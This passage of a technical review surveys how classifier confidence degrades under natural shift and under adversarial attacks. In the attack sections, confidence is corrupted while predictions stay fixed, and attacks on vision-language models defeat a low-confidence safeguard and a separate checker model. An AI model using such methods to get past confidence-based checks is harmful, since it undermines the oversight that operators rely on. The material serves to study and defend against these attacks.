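The two groups also differ in architecture, size and how their pretraining images were altered. Pretraining on ordinary photographs often includes artificial blur and colour changes, while many satellite backbones learn mainly from cropped, flipped or partly masked images. The photograph group may simply have been trained on more degraded images. Lehmann and colleagues also measured the features with only one random seed. They present rigidity as a hypothesis and say that a proper test needs backbones that differ only in their pretraining data. A lack of cloudy images in satellite pretraining can't explain the gap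 between the groups, which also appeared under blur and noise.

The result may not hold for classifiers built in other ways. All the backbones stayed frozen, and fine-tuning them could change how confidence behaves. Lehmann and colleagues did replace the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, which outputs a distribution over possible functions. This roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

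### A new hospital, and how to divide the gap

A change of hospital is a common natural shift in medicine because scanners, staining and patients differ. Rabanser and Papernot tested abstention on Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital than its training images, and on CIFAR-10-C at three severities. On both datasets, the accuracy–coverage curve fell further below the perfect curve under shift, and they conclude that selective classifiers become confidently wrong.

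The size of this gap doesn't show how much of it comes from poor ranking. Only one of the five terms in their bound on the gap measures ranking errors. At coverage c, it is

ranking error = average chance of being right on the best possible selection − average chance of being right on the actual selection

where both selections contain a share c of the images, and the best possible one contains those that the classifier is most likely to get right.

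Suppose a classifier has a 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% chance of being right on images from four equally large groups. Its base accuracy is 60%, so at 50% coverage a perfect ranking would give an accuracy of 100%. The best realistic selection is the first two groups, with an accuracy of 80%. If confidence instead selects the first and third groups, accuracy is 70%, which is 30 points below the perfect ranking. Better ranking could recover only 10 of those points, because nobody can tell in advance which images within a group the classifier will get wrong.

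Rabanser and Papernot plot the whole gap for both CIFAR-10-C and Camelyon17 without separating the ranking term. Lower accuracy may account for much of the widening. If AUROC stayed at 0.85, a fall in accuracy from 0.95 to 0.75 would increase the area of the gap from about 0.01 to 0.05.

On CIFAR-10-C, confidence probably became worse at separating errors from correct predictions, because Mucsányi and colleagues measured a fall in AUROC on the same corrupted images with a different network. There is no such measurement for the new hospital in Camelyon17. Abstention fell further short of the ideal there, but that doesn't show that confidence became worse at finding errors. Reporting the AUROC for both hospitals would help to show whether it did.

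### When the answer or the evidence is missing

Multimodal models, which answer written questions about images or video, face another kind of shift, in which the picture may be clear but the correct answer, or the moment that would reveal it, is missing.

Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, gave 12 such models 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images. They compared eight ways to estimate uncertainty, including the probability of the chosen answer letter and the agreement between ten repeated answers. They then made two new versions of the questions, one with "None of the options is correct" added as a distractor and one with that option replacing the correct answer, so that it became the right choice.

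The distractor lowered the models' accuracy by 0.4 to 6.8 points and had little effect on calibration. Replacing the correct answer lowered accuracy by 12 to 33 points, yet average uncertainty rarely rose, and it fell for some combinations of model and method. The ECE increased for every model and every method.

One possible reason is that softmax confidence measures how much better an option scores than the others, so removing the best option can raise it. Suppose a model gives the correct diagnosis a logit of 5 and two wrong ones logits of 3 and 0. Its confidence in the correct diagnosis is 0.88. If a "none" option with a logit of 0 replaces the correct diagnosis, the probability of the first wrong one rises to 0.91. A model could avoid this by giving "none" a high logit when no diagnosis fits, but these models mostly failed to do so.

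The estimates were already weak on the original questions. The best AUROC for any model was 0.72, for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which answered 47% of the questions correctly. Its estimates were most useful on MRI scans, where its accuracy was 69%. On tissue slides and endoscopy images, its accuracy was 32% to 34%, and almost every method had an AUROC below 0.60. The estimates were least useful where the model made the most errors, but this pattern did not hold for all models.

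Uncertainty on the original question gave some warning of whether the model would get the changed one wrong. The distractor made Qwen2.5-VL-72B switch to a wrong answer on 25% of the questions it had first answered correctly, and the probability of its original answer letter identified these cases with an AUROC of 0.80. Without the correct option, 60% of the answers became wrong, and the AUROC was only 0.65. Fazla and colleagues do not consider this good enough to predict individual failures, but it means that uncertainty can contain information about an answer's stability even when it doesn't react to the change itself.

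Removing frames from a video takes away evidence without degrading the remaining images. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, asked Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 questions about short videos, first with 15 to 18 frames per video and then with six. The model's stated confidence fell only from 0.832 to 0.804, and a second measure, based on the probabilities of the answer letters, rose from 0.870 to 0.876. Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence doesn't show when it lacks evidence.

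But losing frames raised the error rate only from 23.6% to 27.4%, so a fall of about three points in confidence is close to what a calibrated model should show. A fixed confidence threshold of 0.71 also worked as intended. With fewer frames, the system answered 54% of the questions instead of 64%, and its error rate on them stayed at about 9%. Ortiz illustrates the failure with a question about two dogs. After losing the crucial frames, the model answered it wrongly with a confidence of 0.70, so the system would have abstained at the 0.71 threshold.

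A further test in the same study is better evidence of failure, because confidence should follow the chance of being right rather than the number of frames. When all six frames came from the first half of the video, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, while the letter-based confidence fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. With frames from the second half, accuracy was 78.7% and confidence 0.872. Overconfidence nearly doubled both times, from about 5 points to between 8 and 9. The study had only 300 questions, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the increase is what one would expect if the model can't detect that relevant footage is missing.

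Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, but newer ones still make more mistakes when their inputs deteriorate. In *Modality Fault Lines* by Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), heavy visual noise lowered the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 84% to 74% on questions that combined text, images and sound. The experiment didn't measure confidence, so it doesn't show whether newer models are better at signalling such errors.

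### Does confidence follow visible damage and miss unfamiliar content?

Much of the evidence fits this pattern. On ImageNet-C, confidence kept its ranking of predictions as the images degraded. But confidence changed too little under new subtypes, missing answers and partly seen videos, which all leave the images sharp. In the only experiment that compared the two kinds of shift at equal accuracy loss, image damage lowered confidence more than novelty did.

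Satellite images and corrupted CIFAR-10 images are exceptions to the pattern. When cloud covered the whole satellite scene, the damage was clearly visible, but the classifiers stayed confident and their ranking deteriorated. Rigid features from satellite pretraining can't fully explain this, because the backbones pretrained on ordinary photographs also became overconfident under cloud, and their average ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.24.

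The reliability of confidence may depend on whether the network has learned to associate a particular kind of damage with mistakes, rather than on whether a person can see the damage. ImageNet's varied photographs may teach that association, but Lehmann and colleagues used linear classifiers trained only on clean scenes, so nothing in the training linked cloud with error. The skin-lesion experiments by Hekler and colleagues are consistent with this, since networks that had stayed calibrated on corrupted photographs failed to stay calibrated after fine-tuning on medical images.

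This explanation is still untested. If it is right, an engineer couldn't judge by eye which disturbances will lower a model's confidence, or use results from one corruption to predict those from another. Among the satellite classifiers at severity 3, the one built on Swin-Tiny had the lowest ECE under cloud, 0.09 against 0.21 for ViT-L/16. Under motion blur, ViT-L/16 had the lower ECE of the two, 0.04 against 0.09.

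## Can an attacker corrupt the uncertainty while the prediction stays the same?

An attacker can corrupt a classifier's confidence estimates without changing its predictions, whereas fog and blur degrade both. Accuracy stays the same under such an attack, so an operator who monitors only accuracy won't notice it. Researchers have done this to single image classifiers, deep ensembles and, in 2026, vision-language models. In many of these experiments, confidence became worse than random at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones.

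An attacker can corrupt the uncertainty with small changes in confidence. Suppose the attacker lowers the confidence of each right prediction on the first section's ten photographs by 0.04 and raises that of each wrong one by 0.04. Accuracy stays at 60% and mean confidence drops only from 0.94 to 0.93, but the AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.25.

### Two aims

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish two kinds of attack. An overconfidence attack makes predictions look safer than they are. Police who rely on software to count a crowd might then trust a count that is far too low because of bad lighting. An underconfidence attack creates false doubts, so that, for example, a doctor has to recheck scans that the software had read correctly. If x is the image, δ the change to it and U the uncertainty estimate, the two objectives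 are

overconfidence: choose δ to minimise U(x + δ)

underconfidence: choose δ to maximise U(x + δ)

where the size of δ may not exceed ε. Ledda and colleagues let the label change if it happens to. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, add the condition that the predicted class of x + δ must be the same as that of x. Their overconfidence attack minimises 1 minus the confidence, and their underconfidence attack minimises the gap between the two highest class probabilities.

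An attacker who knows which predictions are right can combine the two, as in the example with ten photographs. With K classes, the confidence of a right prediction can fall almost to 1/K without a change of label, and that of a wrong one can rise almost to 1. For a classifier with accuracy a, the largest possible ECE is then

a × (1 − 1/K) + (1 − a) × 1 = 1 − a/K

With 100 classes and 80% accuracy, the maximum calibration error is 0.992. No real attack would quite reach this limit, but high accuracy barely restricts how bad calibration can get.

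How much an attacker can achieve depends on access to the model. An attacker with full access knows the network's weights and can use the gradient to calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the confidence. An attacker with limited access can only send in images and read the outputs. Obadinma and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on a ResNet and a Vision Transformer. In the limited-access attack, they tried one change after another and kept those that moved the confidence in the intended direction without changing the label. A small number of queries was enough to badly distort the confidence of both models.

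### Why lowering confidence can take less than changing a label

Softmax confidence can be easier to disturb than the label. Suppose an attacker moves an image steadily in one direction until its label changes. The class probabilities change continuously along the way, so two classes must tie for the highest probability at the point where the label changes. Two equal probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so confidence is at most one half at that point.

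If the classifier's confidence started above one half, it must therefore have passed through every value from there down to one half before the label changed. Crossing any threshold in that range takes a smaller change to the image than changing the label does. The same argument applies to entropy, which is at least ln 2 (about 0.69) when the top two classes tie, and to the averaged probabilities of an ensemble.

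For example, suppose a two-class classifier labels an image with a logit gap of 4, a confidence of 0.98, and the gap shrinks in proportion to the size of the perturbation. If the system sends every image with a confidence below 0.90 to a reviewer, the attacker only has to reduce the gap to 2.2 to trigger a review, which takes 45% of the perturbation needed to change the label.

The argument doesn't apply to images whose confidence starts below one half, which is common with a thousand classes, or to scores that are not based on class probabilities, such as a distance in feature space. It also gives no reason to think that raising the confidence of a wrong prediction is easy, since an image may have no region of high confidence near it. In a test on a very small network, *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) found that lowering the uncertainty of unfamiliar images was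 harder than raising the uncertainty of familiar ones, though a strong enough attack nearly erased the difference between the two groups.

The way a system abstains determines whether an attacker must raise any confidences to get more errors accepted. With a fixed threshold, lowering the confidence of correct predictions reduces coverage but lets no additional errors through. But if the system always answers the most confident 70% of images, lowering the confidence of correct predictions moves wrong ones into the answered group. With two classes, wrong predictions always have a confidence of at least one half, so an attacker who lowers every correct prediction to just above one half puts nearly all the errors at the top of the ranking without changing their confidence.

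### ImageNet classifiers under attack

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, attacked classifiers on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. In a single step, their method changes every pixel value by ε in the direction that lowers the confidence if the prediction is right and raises it if the prediction is wrong. Accuracy can't change because the method rejects any step that changes the predicted label. It then halves ε and tries again, up to 15 times, and leaves the photograph unaltered if that fails.

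The table shows AURC when the attacker has full access. AURC is the average error rate on answered images across all coverage levels. A random ranking has an AURC equal to the classifier's error rate e. The worst ranking puts every error first and has an AURC of e − e ln e, by the same calculation as for the perfect ranking.

| | No attack | ε = 0.00005 | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | Random ranking | Worst ranking |
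|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.070 | 0.086 | 0.269 | 0.555 | 0.240 | 0.582 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.069 | 0.081 | 0.292 | 0.553 | 0.223 | 0.558 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.090 | 0.112 | 0.377 | 0.625 | 0.282 | 0.638 |
| Ensemble of 3 ResNet-50s | 0.065 | 0.074 | 0.177 | 0.533 | 0.228 | 0.565 |
| Ensemble of 5 ResNet-50s | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.155 | 0.523 | 0.224 | 0.559 |
| Ensemble of 10 ResNet-50s | 0.063 | 0.069 | 0.134 | 0.511 | 0.222 | 0.556 |

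At ε = 0.0005, the single networks' confidences already ranked their predictions worse than random, and at ε = 0.005 the ranking was close to the worst possible. The attacked EfficientNet-B0 still classified 77.7% of all photographs correctly, but almost all of its most confident 20% of predictions were errors.

These perturbations are tiny. Galil and El-Yaniv measure pixel values from 0 to 1, so an ε of 0.0005 is about an eighth of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. An ordinary image file can't store such a change, so the attacker would have to alter the pixel values after the system has read the file. The largest ε in the table is 1.3 steps, but the average change after the halvings was only about half a step, so rounding might weaken that attack too. The result shows how sensitive the confidences are, but it doesn't show that an attacker could do the same damage by uploading an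 image.

With limited access, the attacker could see only the predicted labels and had to compute the gradients on ten other ResNet-50s. This worked best against another ResNet-50, whose AURC rose to 0.437 at ε = 0.005. EfficientNet-B0, which has a different architecture, reached an AURC of 0.185 at the same ε and 0.301 at ε = 0.05, which is more than four times its original value and worse than random.

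Other uncertainty methods did not prevent the damage. With full access to the model and ε = 0.005, the attack raised the AURC of MobileNetV2 with Monte Carlo dropout from 0.095 to 0.623. Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, a network with an output trained to decide when to abstain. In one version trained on CIFAR-10, the error rate on the images it answered rose from 0.7% to 8.3%. Attacking the softmax confidence did slightly more harm here than attacking the abstention output.

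The method's main weakness is that the attacker must know the correct label of every image. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that another accurate model could supply the labels. Some attackers wouldn't need labels. For example, someone who wanted to ruin a loan company could raise the confidence of every "approve" and lower the confidence of every "refuse".

### Dirichlet-based models

Evidential models are Dirichlet-based models, a family designed partly to recognise inputs unlike their training data. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) attacked four such models, using full access to each model. They trained the models on CIFAR-10 and measured how well the uncertainty separated CIFAR-10 pictures from photographs of house numbers. One attack made the CIFAR-10 pictures look unfamiliar, and another made the house numbers look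 familiar.

| AUROC for detecting house numbers | No attack | CIFAR-10 pictures attacked | House numbers attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| PriorNet | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| DDNet | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| EvNet | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

Here the total change across the picture (the square root of the sum of squared changes) is limited to 0.5. If the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, each number can change by about two steps out of 255. Creating false doubt did more damage than hiding real doubt in three of the four models, but the difference was large only for EvNet.

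This experiment tested OOD detection. To test correctness prediction, Kopetzki and colleagues used ordinary attacks, which are designed to change the label without regard to the uncertainty. At the same perturbation size, PostNet's area under the precision–recall curve fell from 0.99 to 0.08. Much of this drop reflects the fall in PostNet's accuracy from 90% to 13%, because a random ranking scores about as high on this metric as the classifier's accuracy. But all four models scored below their own accuracy, so their rankings had become somewhat worse than random.

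The tie argument implies that a changed label comes with low confidence only near the tie. A stronger attack pushes the input past the tie, and confidence in the new, wrong class rises again. Ledda and colleagues observed this in their experiments, where uncertainty grew until the label changed and then fell. This also explains why uncertainty could not be used to recognise attacked pictures in the experiments of Kopetzki and colleagues. At this size of perturbation, their models' scores for telling attacked CIFAR-10 pictures from clean ones were between 0.42 and 0.57, where guessing gives about 0.5.

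### Do ensembles resist better or worse?

Galil and El-Yaniv found that ensembles resisted their attack better than a single network, and that larger ensembles resisted it better than smaller ones. Ledda and colleagues, however, concluded that deep ensembles were the least robust method they tested.

Part of the conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. Galil and El-Yaniv compared ensembles with one ordinary network, while Ledda and colleagues compared an ensemble of five with Monte Carlo dropout and with DUQ, which uses distances to class centres. An ensemble could be better than a single network and worse than dropout.

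On CIFAR-10, Ledda and colleagues measured how much an overconfidence attack reduced the variance between a method's predictions. At ε = 8/255, the variance fell from similar starting levels to about 10⁻⁶ for the ensemble and about 10⁻⁴ for networks trained with dropout. Lower variance gets more images past a fixed threshold, but it harms the ranking by uncertainty only if it changes the images' order. In a second test, they mixed unfamiliar images with ordinary ones and attacked only the unfamiliar ones. As the attack grew stronger, the methods, including ensembles, began to reject the ordinary images first, so the ranking failed as well.

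At ε = 0.0005 in Galil and El-Yaniv's experiments, using an ensemble of ten ResNet-50s halved the attacked AURC, from 0.269 to 0.134. Dropout lowered MobileNetV2's attacked AURC only from 0.377 to 0.343, so the ensemble seems to have been the better protection in these experiments.

This is probably because the attacks differed in strength, since Galil and El-Yaniv took one step and Ledda and colleagues took 150. The members of an ensemble react differently to the same change, so a single step can't work against all of them, but repeated steps can find a change that does. Because dropout is random, an attacker can't tune the image to the versions of the network that will process it. No one has tested this explanation by running both attacks on the same networks. Even against a single step, though, the ensemble had little advantage left at ε = 0.005, where ten networks had an AURC of 0.511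 and one had 0.555. An attacker therefore needs a somewhat larger perturbation against an ensemble, but it is still far too small to notice.

### Vision-language models

All of these classifiers are small and old by current standards. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, attacked four open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters that answer written questions about pictures. They had full access to the models and could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. They saved each altered picture as an ordinary 8-bit image and checked that the model's whole answer still matched the original character for character.

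They tested seven confidence measures. Some used the probability of the words in the answer, some used a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity to predict whether the answer was right, and one used the answer's stability under small internal changes. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, half of them correctly. The median AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.83 before the attack. When the attacker knew which answers were right, the median AUROC fell to 0.09 or below for every model and benchmark. Of the 84 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 83 ended below 0.5 and the other ended at 0.52.

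This study also removes the main weakness of the 2021 attack. In a second version, the attacker didn't know which answers were right and instead lowered high confidences and raised low ones. Khanmohammadi and colleagues could test this fairly on two of the measures, where the AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46. The method works because confidence was already a fairly good guide to correctness, and the better an estimate is, the more accurately an attacker can use it to choose which answers to target.

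The attack would defeat a safeguard that rejects low-confidence answers. Khanmohammadi and colleagues set a fixed confidence threshold that let through 10% of wrong answers on clean images. In the worst case, an attack aimed at a different confidence measure made the safeguard accept 85% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. For one model, the accuracy of accepted answers fell from 74% to 18%, whereas accepting every answer would have given 50%. In all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, an attack aimed directly at the safeguard made the system less accurate than having no safeguard, after adjusting for how often the models are normally wrong.

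A separate model that checks the answers was safer only when the attacker had no access to it. Averaged over twelve pairs of models, the checker's AUROC was 0.66 on clean pictures and 0.57 on pictures altered to fool the answering model. It fell to 0.48 when the attacker could read the checker's scores and to 0.29 when the attacker had full access to the checker.

Long answers were harder to attack. With answers of roughly 90 tokens (words or parts of words), only about 3% of the attack's steps left the text unchanged. For these answers, the classifiers trained on the models' internal activity kept an AUROC of about 0.6 under attack on two of the four models. The probability of the answer's words still failed as a measure of uncertainty on all four.

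### Stated confidence, and whether scale has helped

Many companies don't let users see a language model's internal probabilities, so users ask the model to state its confidence in its reply, such as "80%". Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tried to lower this stated confidence by changing words in the question or adding typing errors. They needed to see only the model's replies. Their most effective rewording method, which swapped, removed or replaced words, lowered the stated confidence on 42% of questions for Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, by an average of 18 points where it worked.

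This is weaker evidence of a separate attack on confidence, because the answers were free to change and often did. If a rewording turns a right answer into a wrong one, confidence should fall. Obadinma and Zhu also didn't try to raise confidence in wrong answers. They did test attacks designed only to cause mistakes, and because stated confidence fell by at most 5%, they call it generally robust to them. But accuracy did fall, so nearly unchanged confidence is a sign of overconfidence rather than reliability.

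The same rewording method lowered average confidence less on the larger models, by 4.7 points on Llama-3-70B and 4.8 on GPT-4o, compared with 7.6 on the two smaller ones. It still worked on about a third of the questions. Obadinma and Zhu draw the same conclusions for both groups. All four models are now well behind the best ones.

Among the four vision-language models, the largest, with 12 billion parameters, had the highest median AUROC under attack on each benchmark. But its best median was only 0.09, and the models differ in much more than size. Size also didn't explain which models resisted attacks on long answers. So far, larger models have at most made these attacks slightly less effective. Researchers have not tried the full-access attacks on the largest commercial models, whose weights are secret, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that a picture altered for one model did not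 work on another. Secrecy may therefore protect those models better than size does. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) extends label-preserving attacks beyond pictures and text to graph neural networks, which classify items partly by their connections to one another.

### Why robustness to corruption doesn't carry over

An attack can change confidence much more than random noise of the same size. For a small perturbation, the change in confidence is approximately the sum of gᵢδᵢ over all pixel values, where δᵢ is the change to value i and gᵢ is the change in confidence per unit change in that value. If every value changes by ε, an attacker can choose the signs of the changes so that all the terms have the same sign, for a total of ε Σ|gᵢ|. With random signs, most of the terms cancel, and the typical total is ε√(Σgᵢ²). A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If they all affected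 confidence equally, the attack would change confidence by √150,528, or about 388, times as much as the noise.

The direction matters even more than the distance. Fog doesn't depend on whether the classifier is right, but an attacker pushes the uncertainty of right and wrong predictions in opposite directions, which is the most efficient way to destroy the ranking.

In the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, the accuracy of an ImageNet ResNet-50 collapsed under corruption, but its uncertainty ranking held up. In the experiment by Galil and El-Yaniv, an attack almost completely reversed the ranking of another ImageNet ResNet-50 while its accuracy stayed at exactly 76.01%. The two networks were trained differently, but an engineer could not have predicted the second result from the first. A flat AUROC curve on ImageNet-C is evidence that the ranking withstands corruptions such as bad weather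 and poor cameras, but it gives no assurance when an attacker can alter the input.

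## Can uncertainty be made to withstand attack, and is there a limit in principle?

Training a classifier on attacked images makes its confidence harder to manipulate, but there is little evidence on how well that confidence still ranks right predictions above wrong ones when an attack targets the ranking. In principle, letting a classifier abstain can at most double the size of the perturbations it withstands, unless extra computing time alone could make classifiers far more robust.

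### Training on attacked images

The standard defence is adversarial training, which chooses the network's weights to minimise

average over training images x of [ highest loss on x + δ, for any δ of size at most ε ]

For each training image, the developer uses an attack to search for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image, then repeats the search with the new weights. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated small steps in the direction that increases the loss and limits each pixel's total change to ε.

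Although this training rewards only correct labels, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues argue in *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks* that it also protects the uncertainty estimates. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2024 and later in *Pattern Recognition*.

Their theoretical argument assumes two classes, A and B, and unlimited training data. Let z be the chance that an image with a given appearance belongs to class A, and p the probability that the network gives to A. Ordinary training minimises

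−z log p − (1 − z) log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = z, so the ideal network is calibrated. Now suppose an attacker can always lower the probability of the correct class by b. The loss becomes

−z log(p − b) − (1 − z) log(1 − p − b)

Setting the derivative to zero gives p = z − b(2z − 1). With z = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the network's optimal output is p = 0.74. Adversarial training therefore pulls confidence towards one half and makes the network underconfident on clean images.

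Ledda and colleagues infer that adversarial training gives some protection against both attacks that raise uncertainty and attacks that lower it. With two classes, uncertainty is greatest where the classes tie, and adversarial training keeps more images away from a tie. An attacker who wants false certainty has to start from a lower confidence, so reaching a given high confidence takes a bigger change.

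The protection is probably weaker in practice than this suggests, because an attacker can push an image below a high threshold long before the classes tie. An operator who knows the network is underconfident will also lower the threshold, which removes the attacker's disadvantage. The derivation treats b as a fixed number, although it depends on the network, and assumes training reaches an equilibrium. Ledda and colleagues offer the theory as a guide for research and say its assumptions don't fully match real training.

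### How far an attacker can still move the uncertainty

Ledda and colleagues tested the idea on 23 adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. They used PGD to find the highest and lowest entropy an attacker could reach on each of 8,000 test images per dataset, and they call the difference the uncertainty span. The perturbation limit ε was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table shows six of the models.

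| | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Mean uncertainty span |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (2022) | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 93.3% | 71.1% | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 (2023) | 93.7% | 63.9% | 0.92 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L (2023) | 78.0% | 58.5% | 1.35 |
| ImageNet, Swin-L (2023) | 78.9% | 59.6% | 1.80 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (2019) | 62.6% | 29.2% | 2.27 |

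These spans cover about 15% to 40% of the range that entropy can take with ten or a thousand classes. A fifteenth CIFAR-10 model had an even smaller span, 0.15, but Ledda and colleagues mark it as unreliable because gradient-based attacks are known to fail on its design even where other attacks succeed.

Models with high accuracy under attack tended to have smaller spans, but there were clear exceptions. The ResNet-18 in the first row had one of the lowest accuracies under attack, yet nearly the smallest span. It was also the most underconfident of the fifteen CIFAR-10 models, with a gap of 0.39 between its accuracy and its confidence, and underconfidence alone can shrink the span.

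Suppose an attack cuts a two-class logit gap from 4 to 2. The entropy rises from 0.09 to 0.37, a change of 0.28. If the network divided all its logits by 4, the same attack would cut the gap from 1 to 0.5, and the entropy would rise only from 0.58 to 0.66. With two classes, this division doesn't change how entropy ranks the images, so the attack would harm the ranking just as much. A small span is therefore weak evidence of a robust ranking.

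For the four CIFAR-10 models with the best combination of accuracy and span, the entropies on clean images lay mostly between 0.6 and 1.8, and the mean spans were 0.35 to 0.38. An attacker could therefore move a typical image's entropy across almost a third of that range, enough to reverse the entropy ranking of many pairs of right and wrong predictions, but not most of them.

The overconfidence attack improved one model's calibration and worsened another's. The ImageNet ConvNeXt-L was underconfident by 0.16 on clean images, and the attack reduced this to 0.02. The 2019 ResNet-50 went from underconfident by 0.06 to overconfident by 0.20.

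All 23 models were defended, so these results don't show how much adversarial training helped. Ledda and colleagues compared an undefended network with an adversarially trained one for segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. The mean span, which could be at most 3.04, was 2.64 for the undefended network and 0.25 for the adversarially trained one. The difference is large, but the two networks also had different architectures, so adversarial training may not explain all of it.

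Ledda and colleagues also tested whether the networks could spot unfamiliar images. They mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with 800 pictures from ten classes that the networks had never seen, and attacked only the unfamiliar ones. For five of the six networks, the AUROC for telling the two groups apart fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68. For the sixth, the WideResNet-28-10 in the table, it fell to 0.35. Most of the defended networks thus kept some ability to spot unfamiliar pictures. In the group's earlier work, a similar attack had destroyed that ability in undefended networks.

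The study doesn't include the attack on the ranking that did the most damage to undefended classifiers. The uncertainty span limits what such an attack can achieve, but Ledda and colleagues don't report an AUROC for correctness prediction under it. In an earlier defence, Obadinma and colleagues trained networks on images from an attack of this kind.

### Training the evidence as well as the label

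Sournac and colleagues propose evidential adversarial training, a method that includes uncertainty in the training target. The method, published in July 2026, combines an evidential model with an attack on the model's evidence.

1. The network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each class. Adding 1 to each amount gives the numbers α, and dividing each α by their sum gives the class probabilities. The entropy of these probabilities is the uncertainty estimate.
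2. Starting from a random perturbation, PGD searches for the change to the image that shifts the logarithms of the α values most. This attack needs no label, and it can target the total evidence as well as the predicted class.
3. The weights then change so as to lower a loss with two parts:

total loss = evidential loss on the clean image + β × (difference between the clean and the perturbed log α)

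The evidential loss rewards evidence for the correct class and penalises evidence for other classes. The weight β = 20 puts heavy emphasis on keeping the evidence stable. The log α values behave like logits, because applying softmax to them gives exactly the class probabilities, but they also record the amount of evidence. Comparing α values instead of their logarithms lowered the average of clean and attacked accuracy from 71.5% to 67.3%.

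The table compares the method with standard adversarial training and with IKL-AT, a 2024 method that had the highest accuracy under attack in this comparison. All three used a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with simple augmentation. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard series of four attacks with fixed settings, at ε = 8/255.

| | Standard | IKL-AT | Evidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean | 85.1% | 85.0% | 88.2% |
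| Accuracy, attacked | 51.6% | 56.2% | 55.4% |
| AUROC, clean | 0.868 | 0.814 | 0.857 |
| AUROC, attacked | 0.975 | 0.932 | 0.970 |
| AUGRC, clean | 0.028 | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| AUGRC, attacked | 0.123 | 0.113 | 0.107 |

Sournac and colleagues found a trade-off in several methods, including IKL-AT. IKL-AT classifies more attacked images correctly than a model with standard training, but its confidence separates correct from incorrect predictions less well. The evidential method mostly avoids this drawback and has the best AUGRC.

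The evidential method's advantage over standard training comes entirely from accuracy, since its AUROC is slightly lower both with and without the attack. Its advantage over IKL-AT under attack comes from how it ranks predictions by uncertainty. When Sournac and colleagues averaged over four kinds of augmentation and over clean and attacked images, the evidential method had an AUGRC of 0.065, compared with 0.077 for the best of the six other methods. On a smaller network, PreActResNet-18, standard training did slightly better on average AUGRC with two of the four augmentations.

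The same tables show that a network's uncertainty ranking can decline less than its accuracy even when it is trained on only 50,000 small pictures, at least under moderate corruption. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the accuracy of the standard adversarially trained WideResNet fell from 60.6% to 50.0%, but its AUROC barely changed, from 0.828 to 0.826. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy fell from 85.1% to 76.1% and AUROC only from 0.868 to 0.851. Mucsányi and colleagues had seen AUROC fall along with accuracy on CIFAR-10-C with ordinary training. The comparison is loose, because the figures in these tables are averages over all severities and the AUROC started lower than the 0.95 of the best ordinary methods.

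### Why AUROC can rise under attack

Every method in the table above ranks its predictions better under attack than on clean images, and so does the PreActResNet-18 with standard adversarial training and simple augmentation. The table splits this model's AUGRC into the part due to the classifier and the part due to the ranking.

| | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.85% | 48.12% |
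| AUROC | 0.836 | 0.961 |
| Classifier's errors | 0.016 | 0.135 |
| Ranking's errors | 0.024 | 0.010 |
| AUGRC | 0.041 | 0.144 |

The part due to the classifier grew eightfold, while the part due to the ranking fell by more than half. Taken at face value, these changes mean that the uncertainty estimate improved while the classifier got worse.

But AutoAttack is designed only to change the label. It isn't designed to make the wrong prediction look certain, or to lower the confidence of a prediction it can't change. Sournac and colleagues also evaluated their models with PGD, which has the same goal, but they didn't test an attack on confidence. The high AUROC is therefore not evidence that the ranking would resist an attacker who targets it.

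The way AutoAttack works may explain much of the rise. Its standard software returns the original image when none of its attacks changes the label, and it does not attack images the classifier already gets wrong. If the AUROC was computed on these outputs, every correct prediction kept the confidence it had on the clean image. The attack probably failed on images that already had high confidence and turned those with lower confidence into new errors. Of every 100 test images, the classifier got 18 wrong before the attack and another 34 because of it.

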